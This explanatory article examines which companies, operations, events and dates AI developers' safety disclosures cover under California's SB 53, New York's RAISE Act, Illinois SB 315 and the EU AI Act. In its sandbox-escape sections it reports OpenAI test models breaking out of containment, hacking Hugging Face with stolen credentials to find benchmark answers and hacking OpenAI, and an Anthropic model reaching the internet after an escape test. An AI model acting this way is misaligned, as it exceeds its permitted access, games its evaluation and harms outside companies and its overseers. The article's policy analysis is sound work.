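# Scope of Safety Disclosures by AI Developers: Affiliates, Contractors and Third-Party Deployments

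## What does the scope of a safety disclosure decide?

AI developers, the organisations that train AI models or have them trained, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions against them. Some laws require developers to send further documents to governments. Each document has a scope, meaning the companies, people, operations, events and dates it covers. Anything outside the scope goes unreported, even if every sentence in the document is accurate. Scope therefore affects what a reader can conclude when a document doesn't mention something. A developer that lists no accidents for the past six months may have had none, or it may have had several outside the scope, such as at a contractor's office, in an outside laboratory's test, or in the week after the report closed.

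### The main kinds of disclosure

The most familiar kind of safety disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model release. OpenAI introduced its card for GPT-5.6 as a report of its work on the model's safety risks before deployment. A system card covers one model or family of models, at a time when few people outside the company have used it. Customers read it to decide whether to adopt the model, and researchers read it to compare releases. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and allows a system card to serve as that report.

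Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to publishing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In the first, the *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic described the document as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including its security controls and safeguards. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the August risk report revealed an internal model that appeared to be stronger than the company's best released one. Anthropic had no plan to release the model, so it would not have had a system card, which is published with a release.

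Anthropic's chief executive approves each risk report, the board and a separate body of trustees receive it, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted text. The public gets a redacted version. Outside specialists may get more than the public does. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research.

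Developers also publish standalone incident reports. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, OpenAI described failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks and explained that it had paused access. Readers of such reports include the people harmed, competitors with the same weakness, and politicians. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, has written to Anthropic questioning its account of several incidents. These reports are mostly voluntary, so developers choose when to publish them and which cases to include. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed one of its model's failures at least ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic (2026) said it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, for its September report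 on misuse of Claude, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from the report.

Some safety disclosures are confidential filings to governments. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident, which is one of a short list of grave events, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, including unreleased ones. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through a records request, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies shared with legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. In Europe, companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*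 (2025) explains.

A confidential filing lets a company tell an official about a security hole that it could not safely describe in public, but outsiders cannot check what the filing leaves out. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer. The outlet reported that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use summaries public, that companies opposed this, and that a single science adviser now reviews them.

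### Five choices that make up scope

Someone has to decide which legal person makes the disclosure, known as the reporting entity. A large group may have several. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns the Californian duties to OpenAI OpCo LLC and the European ones to OpenAI Ireland Limited. If an affiliate (a company under the same control) ran a model abroad and lost control of it, a report covering only the signing company would omit the accident.

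The scope also decides whose operations a disclosure covers. The narrowest scope includes only the products that the developer sells. Wider scopes add internal use, then contractors' work, then tests by external evaluators, and finally third-party deployments, in which someone else runs the model. OpenAI's framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, agents running on an Anthropic model carried out hacking during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A disclosure limited to the developer's own operations would leave out that incident.

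Even within a covered operation, only some events count. A developer can choose to disclose only actual harm, or to include near misses or any behaviour that surprised its staff. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, during a test. One commentator quoted by Transformer concluded that the break-in seemingly fell short of a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The choice of subject also limits what a developer discloses. Anthropic's risk reports cover a wide range of the company's operations but concentrate on a few catastrophic threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the core threats.

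The scope of a disclosure also decides whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A company can report only what it knows, but that may mean what its safety team knows, what any employee knows, or what anyone working on its behalf knows. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press among the channels through which it learns of incidents. If a worker at a labelling vendor sees a model give dangerous instructions and tells only a supervisor there, the developer can truthfully state that it knows of no such case. SB 53 sets a 15-day reporting deadline that runs from "discovering" an incident, but does not define the word.

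Dates are the easiest of the five to overlook. A periodic report has a coverage date, the last day whose events it takes into account, and Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days between that date and publication. It used all 30 for the report it published on 14 August 2026, which covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That report would not have had to include an accident on 16 July. Anthropic may add later information but does not promise that such additions are complete. Its policy requires updates between reports only when riskier models arrive, so an accident would not trigger one.

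### Who runs a model, and what the developer can see

These choices matter more because many organizations handle a model after it leaves the developer, and the developer can see less of what happens to it at each step. The table shows the usual situation, which varies with contracts and technical settings.

| Who runs the model | What the developer can usually see | How it can stop a run |
|---|---|---|
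| Its own training and research staff | Full logs, where it keeps them | Shut the run down |
| Labelling vendors and their workers | Conversations on its own servers, but little of what happens at the vendor | Cut off the vendor's access |
| External evaluators | That an account is active, sometimes without the content | Cut off access, once it learns of a problem |
| Cloud providers that resell the model | Whatever the contract lets the provider pass on | Often by asking the provider to act |
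| Customers who connect directly | Requests and answers, for as long as it may keep them | Suspend the account |
| Volunteers with a downloaded copy | Nothing, unless they choose to share it | No technical means |

Workers at labelling vendors write examples, rank a model's answers and try to provoke bad ones while the model is still in training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, records that Anthropic acknowledges using data-labelling services and paid contractors but treats further details about its outside vendors as proprietary. A reader of the system card therefore learns that other firms took part, but not which ones.

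Developers sometimes deliberately give up the ability to see what external evaluators do with their models. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub, a web page that lists its safety practices, that outside tests use "zero data retention" settings when eligible, so that the content is not stored. This is reasonable because a developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, or be suspected of doing so. But if a test goes wrong, the evaluator may hold the only full record.

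After release, some customers connect to the developer directly, and others go through a cloud provider that hosts the model on its own machines. Not all of Anthropic's safeguards apply on cloud platforms by default. For example, Anthropic says it detects child sexual abuse material on its "first-party services". The company acknowledged in its February risk report that it knew less about exactly how others used Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own internal use. How much a developer can see of a volunteer-run deployment depends on how the volunteers run the model. A group that works through an ordinary account leaves the same traces as a paying customer, but the developer gets no traces from a group that downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and runs them on its own computers.

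Having logs does not guarantee that a developer knows about an incident either. Anthropic had transcripts of its own evaluations in which models had unintended access to the internet; Mowshowitz put the number of such runs at 141,006. According to the Casar office's summary of Anthropic's account, the earliest resulting incident dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, until the company began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. A disclosure rule covering all runs for which the developer held logs would have included these from the start, while a rule limited to what staff had noticed would have missed them until the review.

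### The case for wide scope and the case for narrow scope

People who favour wide scope point out that the same model runs in all these places. If it tends to break out of test environments, or to help a would-be poisoner, the tendency is in the weights, and a customer or an evaluator may be the first to encounter it. A disclosure limited to the developer's own premises then excludes evidence about what it is meant to assess. It may also reward a developer for moving its riskier work elsewhere. Anthropic's August report shows what a wider scope can bring in. In it, the company disclosed the contractor conversations in The Next Web's headline, which had run for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

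Other industries offer some indirect evidence on this side. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical fields and argued that broad coverage matters most where information is scattered among many parties, as it probably is along the AI supply chain. By "coverage" they mean the range of people whom a system invites to report. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, in which one central system supplied most of the reports but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff accounted for 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from elsewhere. This evidence favours hearing from evaluators, customers and users, which a government could arrange without making the developer answer for all of them in a single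 document.

Defenders of narrow scope argue that it makes disclosures more accurate. A developer can vouch for runs that it controls and can inspect, but for the rest it must guess or repeat what others tell it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a careful company lawyer may well prefer a short, checked report to a long one that relies on customers' accounts. Wider coverage would also be expensive. The August risk report was already 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count, and covering more would require new contract terms, log-sharing and investigations at firms that may have no duty to answer the developer. Duplicate reports are another burden. When a hospital, its cloud provider and the developer all report one failure, an official may count three, and California has one adviser reading the internal-use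 filings. The aircraft study weakens this objection somewhat, because some duplicates included details that the original reports lacked.

The worry about outside testing is harder to answer. If every mishap in an evaluator's laboratory were included in the developer's safety record, developers would have a reason to grant less access, and evaluators would have a reason to run less aggressive tests. Evaluators know they depend on developers for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let any company withdraw silently partway through and redact non-public information about itself. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act gives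 evaluators who speak up no protection from retaliation. Wei and Heim make the related point that penalties can deter the people whose reports a safety system needs.

Any estimate of how much testing a wider rule would discourage is a prediction. METR's pilot cannot settle the question, because the published report would not show whether a company had withdrawn. A narrow scope works well when the evaluator, cloud provider or customer reports what the developer's disclosure leaves out. If nobody else has a duty to report, as may be true of a volunteer group running a downloaded model, an event outside the developer's scope goes unreported.

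## Which companies in a corporate group count as the developer?

An AI developer often consists of several companies. One may train the model, another may sell it in Europe, and a parent that does neither may own both. Legislators have had to decide which of these companies makes the safety disclosures and whether the disclosures should cover what the others do.

### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model. The person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations on the model, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or other material change by the developer. SB 53 does not define "person", though lawyers normally read the word to include companies. The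 phrase "initiated the training of" may cover a parent company that orders a training run and leaves the work to a subsidiary.

A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Compliance in a Global AI Market* that the two thresholds are meant to confine the rules to a limited number of developers and match oversight to the scale of the risk.

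Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report and file the incident reports. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and file the confidential summaries about internal use. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. An affiliate's revenue can therefore determine whether a developer that hides an incident risks a fine under the act.

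Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls the start-up, the start-up is a large frontier developer. If the company instead holds 20 percent of the shares without having control, its revenue does not count, and the start-up has only the lighter duties.

SB 53's definition of affiliate depends on "control", which the law doesn't define. The definition closely follows one in US securities rules, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. A court might borrow that test, and a minority investor with strong contractual rights could conceivably meet it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, another law firm guide, warns that affiliates could "potentially" include major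 investors.

The act adds up revenue across a group, but it has no matching rule for computing power. Suppose one company trains a base model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and a sister company fine-tunes it with another 0.4 × 10^26. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But the definition of frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and on a literal reading neither company has used enough. The wording also allows California's attorney general, who enforces the act, to argue that the original run counts towards the sister company's total, or that one company initiated both stages.

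### Do the duties reach what affiliates do?

SB 53 uses the word "affiliate" only in its definitions. No clause requires an affiliate to file anything as an affiliate, or requires a developer to describe its affiliates' work. The act still covers some of an affiliate's activities, because several duties apply to the developer's models even when another company runs them. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a sister company loses control of the model while running it and someone dies, the incident pertains to the developer's model even though it happened on another company's premises.

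The developer must discover an incident before it has to report it, and SB 53 has no rule that treats a sister company's knowledge as the developer's own. If the sister company's managers don't tell the developer about an incident, the developer may have no duty to report it.

It is even less clear how the law treats everyday use by a sister company. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, and must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. A large developer's confidential summaries cover risks from "internal use". The California Legislature did not define either "third party" or "internal use". A developer that shares an unreleased model with a sister company must normally publish a report if that company is a third party. If the sister company counts as part of the developer, its use is internal and the developer sends any risk assessment of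 that use to the state in confidence.

A lawyer could try to avoid both duties by arguing that a separate company with the same owner is neither "internal" to the developer nor a "third party". A court would probably resist this, since judges must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes. The public report is easier to avoid, because sharing a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A sister laboratory could therefore do research on an unreleased model for months with no public report, and only the confidential summaries might mention it.

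Changing these definitions would take new legislation. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The department must start by January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its list of definitions to review includes both kinds of developer, but not "affiliate", "third party" or "internal use".

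### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have since adopted most of California's scheme. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same two types of developer, which the law firm DWT traces to California in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. *The Frontier Act*, a federal proposal from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also counts a developer and its affiliates together, over a 36-month period.

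| Law | Who answers for a model | How affiliates count | Ownership statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whoever trained it or initiated the training | Revenue only | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Revenue only | Every two years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Revenue only | Every year |
| EU AI Act | Whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Not part of the definition | None |

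New York and Illinois both define "person" to include joint ventures and a "group of persons acting in concert". The second category might close the gap for training runs split between two sister companies, because a prosecutor could treat the companies as one person and add their computing power together. Illinois also left out California's phrase about what "the person has used", so a company that takes a model over the threshold looks more clearly covered there. In both New York and Illinois, a joint venture that two firms set up to train a model is a developer in its own right, but if neither firm controls it, neither firm's revenue makes it "large".

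New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles this out as the Illinois act's main step beyond the other two states' laws. From 2028, an auditor must examine a large developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the developer, its employees and its contractors follow them, but the act does not include affiliates in that list. The act also forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other. This ban does not mention affiliates either, so it does not clearly exclude an auditor in which the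 developer's parent has invested.

#### Ownership statements

New York and Illinois require large developers to tell the state who owns them. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current ownership statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer, or did so in the past five years. For publicly traded companies, the cut-off is 50 percent. An investor with 15 percent would appear in a private developer's statement but could be left out of the next one if the developer went public. US securities rules reduce the effect of this difference, because they already require most holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves.

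Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* gives the penalty for ignoring New York's rule as $1,000 a day, and Illinois sets the same penalty. Illinois will also publish the names of developers that have filed. Both acts exempt incident reports, but not ownership statements, from public records requests, though other exemptions may apply to the statements.

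These statements help an official trace who controls the developer, but they are much less useful for finding its sister companies. A developer must give its trading names, its offices in the state and its owners. It need not list its subsidiaries or the other companies its parent owns, or say which of these companies can run its models.

#### The European "provider"

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for providers of general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

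A company becomes a frontier developer under California law by training a model, but to be a provider under EU law it must also bring the model to market. Different companies in a group can therefore be responsible for reporting on the same model in California and the EU. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but a group can instead make one of its European companies the provider.

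### The definitions applied to real companies

OpenAI has made OpenAI Ireland Limited its European provider, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. Under OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is above both companies and controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose). That control very probably makes the Foundation an affiliate under the state laws. Its revenue would then count towards the $500 million threshold, but it would have no reporting duties unless it had itself trained a model or initiated the training.

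The Foundation still has a part in safety decisions, since OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to a safety committee of the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit kept full control only in the narrow area of safety. It also found early signs that the nonprofit was supervising the PBC less closely than the restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access it needs for that supervision, though it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. If the campaign is right, a disclosure rule based on what the controlling entity knows could miss information held by the operating company.

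Most of the promises in OpenAI's framework are in the name of "OpenAI", which the document never defines as a legal person. The two named companies are responsible for compliance, but it is unclear whether a promise to investigate incidents also covers the PBC or other subsidiaries.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was more exact and also narrower. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) defines "xAI" in its first line as xAI LLC, and contains no mention of SpaceX or of affiliates. Yet the framework took effect on 30 June 2026, months after the rocket company SpaceX and xAI had agreed to merge. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX had described xAI to investors as a subsidiary and had warned of regulatory risks to it under the European, Californian and New York laws. Investors in the parent therefore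 learned of the group's exposure to these laws, while the safety commitments themselves stayed with one subsidiary.

According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), the AI business and the social network X, both under XAI Holdings, had little revenue compared with SpaceX. Because affiliates' revenue counts, SpaceX's revenue would make xAI a large developer even if xAI had earned less than $500 million. The merger may not have changed much here, because the common owner of affiliates can be an individual. If Elon Musk already controlled both companies, they were affiliates before the merger. The share sale planned in SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, would affect ownership statements, because with a publicly traded parent, xAI would need to list only those who own half of it or more.

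xAI does use information from elsewhere in the group. Its framework includes monitoring of public comments on X among the ways it may learn of an incident. But if SpaceX engineers ran an unreleased Grok model and it misbehaved, nothing in the framework would clearly require them to tell xAI.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. A research unit is not necessarily a legal person, so the frontier developer may be Google itself. In that case, the use of an unreleased Gemini model by engineers in Google's search business would be internal use. The same work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, would take place at an affiliate. Because California leaves key terms undefined, it is uncertain how the law would treat Waymo's use, even though the model and the risk could be the same as at Google.

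Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest corporate backers, both offer its Claude models on their cloud platforms. Steptoe's warning about major investors matters little here because Anthropic's own revenue is far above $500 million. A minority stake without control would not make either company an affiliate, and hosting a model is not training it. Google is a frontier developer because of Gemini, but its duty to report covers "its" frontier models, and Claude is most naturally read as Anthropic's. If Google's cloud staff saw Claude cause a critical safety incident, Google could reasonably conclude that only Anthropic had to report it.

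Anthropic has two safety documents with different legal weight. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* identifies the Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for complying with SB 53 and other rules, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. Breaking a wider promise about affiliates in a voluntary policy would not carry that penalty, although a false statement about managing catastrophic risk still could.

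### One company or the whole group

The main argument for covering the whole group is that its owners can place a research team, a set of logs or the model itself in whichever company has the fewest duties. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, so a developer that transferred its model to a sister company could argue that the model was no longer "its" model and that the sister company had never trained one. New York and Illinois anticipated such transfers, but they require only a new ownership statement. The penalty for operating without a statement applies to "any person" but does not cover missing incident reports. New York also lets a developer argue that another person or entity, which could be a sister company, was responsible for a harm.

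This argument rests more on incentives and statutory wording than on any documented example of a developer moving work to avoid a report. Groups create subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, such as tax, employment law and European sales, and a company that wanted to hide a dangerous project would also have to keep its own staff quiet. Still, the gap can cause trouble even when nobody intends to evade the rules, because a sister company with no duty to report may never set up a way to tell the developer about a problem.

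The case for limiting the duty to the company that trains the model is that this company holds the training records and test results and employs the people who can interpret a strange failure. Most affiliates have nothing comparable. Requiring each of them to file would extend the duty to SpaceX's rocket factories, and would produce either empty reports or several accounts of the same event. It could also lead each company to assume that another had reported.

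OpenAI's arrangements weaken the knowledge argument. OpenAI Ireland Limited answers to European officials for models developed by a group whose research is mostly in the United States, so it must rely on colleagues in other companies for much of what it reports. The group evidently expects its companies to share that information. The training company's expertise is a good reason to make it the reporting entity, but its report could still cover what sister companies do with the model.

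Information should also be easier to collect inside a corporate group than outside it, because a parent can order its subsidiaries to hand over logs, whereas a developer has to negotiate with a customer for them. But a subsidiary cannot give its parent orders. xAI LLC cannot compel SpaceX to disclose how SpaceX uses Grok, so a rule that applied only to xAI would fail when SpaceX held the information. Legislators would have to put a duty on the parent as well. Even that would not cover a minority investor that hosts the model, because neither the investor nor the developer can give the other orders.

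## Which operations and events must be reported by law?

Even a company that clearly has to make disclosures must report only certain events to the government. California, New York and Illinois call these events critical safety incidents, while the EU AI Act calls them serious incidents. Both terms mainly cover harm that has already happened, so a developer may have no duty to report a dangerous failure that injured nobody.

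### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws list the same four kinds of event.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
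| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident where the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people, the developer would not have to report it, because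 bad advice is not one of the three.

The laws also leave out some serious security failures. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result. Legislators chose this limit when they amended SB 53 to cover certain kinds of incident only if they actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not add to what the developer must report.

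California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer there cannot wait for its investigation to finish. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The signed Illinois act kept the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

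Only California's law was in force in the summer of 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois, where the audit and transparency duties start a year later.

A developer's report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, though officials have no duty to review what they send. Legislators and the governor will receive anonymised, combined information about the incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

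### Internal use, evaluations and federal work

A critical safety incident can involve an unreleased model and no customers. California's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. If an unreleased model caused a death inside an OpenAI laboratory through a loss of control, OpenAI would have to report it.

Large developers must submit confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that schedule, and in New York the state office must agree to it. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its own published safety framework. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the legal think tank LawAI, Arnold and Llerena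 (2026) warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum for them, companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

SB 53 has no general exemption for testing. Its definition of an incident makes an exception for evaluations only in the deception category, which excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exception in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running in July 2026. An earlier case reported by KQED suggests how far the exception might extend. A researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send word that it had got out. It did so, and then worked out a way to reach the wider internet. The test was meant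 to elicit the escape, but arguably not the model's move to the wider internet.

The exemption for federal work is also partial. Risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" do not count as catastrophic risks. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would not have to report it as catastrophic harm. But the reporting categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not depend on catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the developer would still have to report if the military lost control of the model and someone died. However, a secrecy clause in a defence contract might block a report to California, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

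### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen login details, to look for the answers to the test.

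Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that later investigations found that the attack was much larger and more severe than first reported, and that OpenAI's agents had also hacked OpenAI itself.

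Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage appeared limited. The break-in therefore did not qualify as stolen weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena check each of that category's conditions and conclude that it is unclear whether the break-in had to be reported.

**Did the models deceive OpenAI?** They got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public reports did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. Getting past a security measure does not always involve deception. Using stolen login details looks more like deception, but the agents used them against Hugging Face, and the law counts only deception of the developer. The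 later finding that agents hacked OpenAI itself strengthens the case that they subverted its controls, but does not prove that they used deception.

Experts also disagree about how to describe such behaviour. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". Khlaaf argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that was carrying out its assigned task. A company that shared this view could sincerely conclude that it had no deception to report.

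Arnold and Llerena think the test arguably was not designed to elicit the behaviour. ExploitGym was meant to draw out hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled environment, and to their knowledge nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking and did, but that reply is weak because the relevant behaviour under the act is deceiving the developer, not hacking in general.

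**Did the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking skills make an agent's actions potentially more harmful, but so do most other improvements in capability, and the break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One could reasonably argue that the condition was met, because unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control are both on the act's list of catastrophic dangers. The models did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. SB 53 provides no method for deciding how much a small incident raises the risk of a large one, or what earlier level of risk to compare against.

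A developer must report only if all of these conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, since finding out whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown often takes an investigation, and incident reports are supposed to supply the information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong but the work is not finished.

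An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials learned of the break-in, but a less forthcoming company might have told nobody. When KQED published its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed a testing incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other developers had no such incidents or chose not to disclose them.

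### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

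A single death can make an incident reportable, even if the model did not deceive anyone or escape control. A developer would probably have to report a case in which a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no fixed deadline, but the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that signed it. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

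| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports contain much more than the American ones. Under the code, they cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in what happened, the company's response, a root cause analysis and related patterns such as near misses. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, so it is bound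 by the general duty under Article 55 but not by the code's deadlines.

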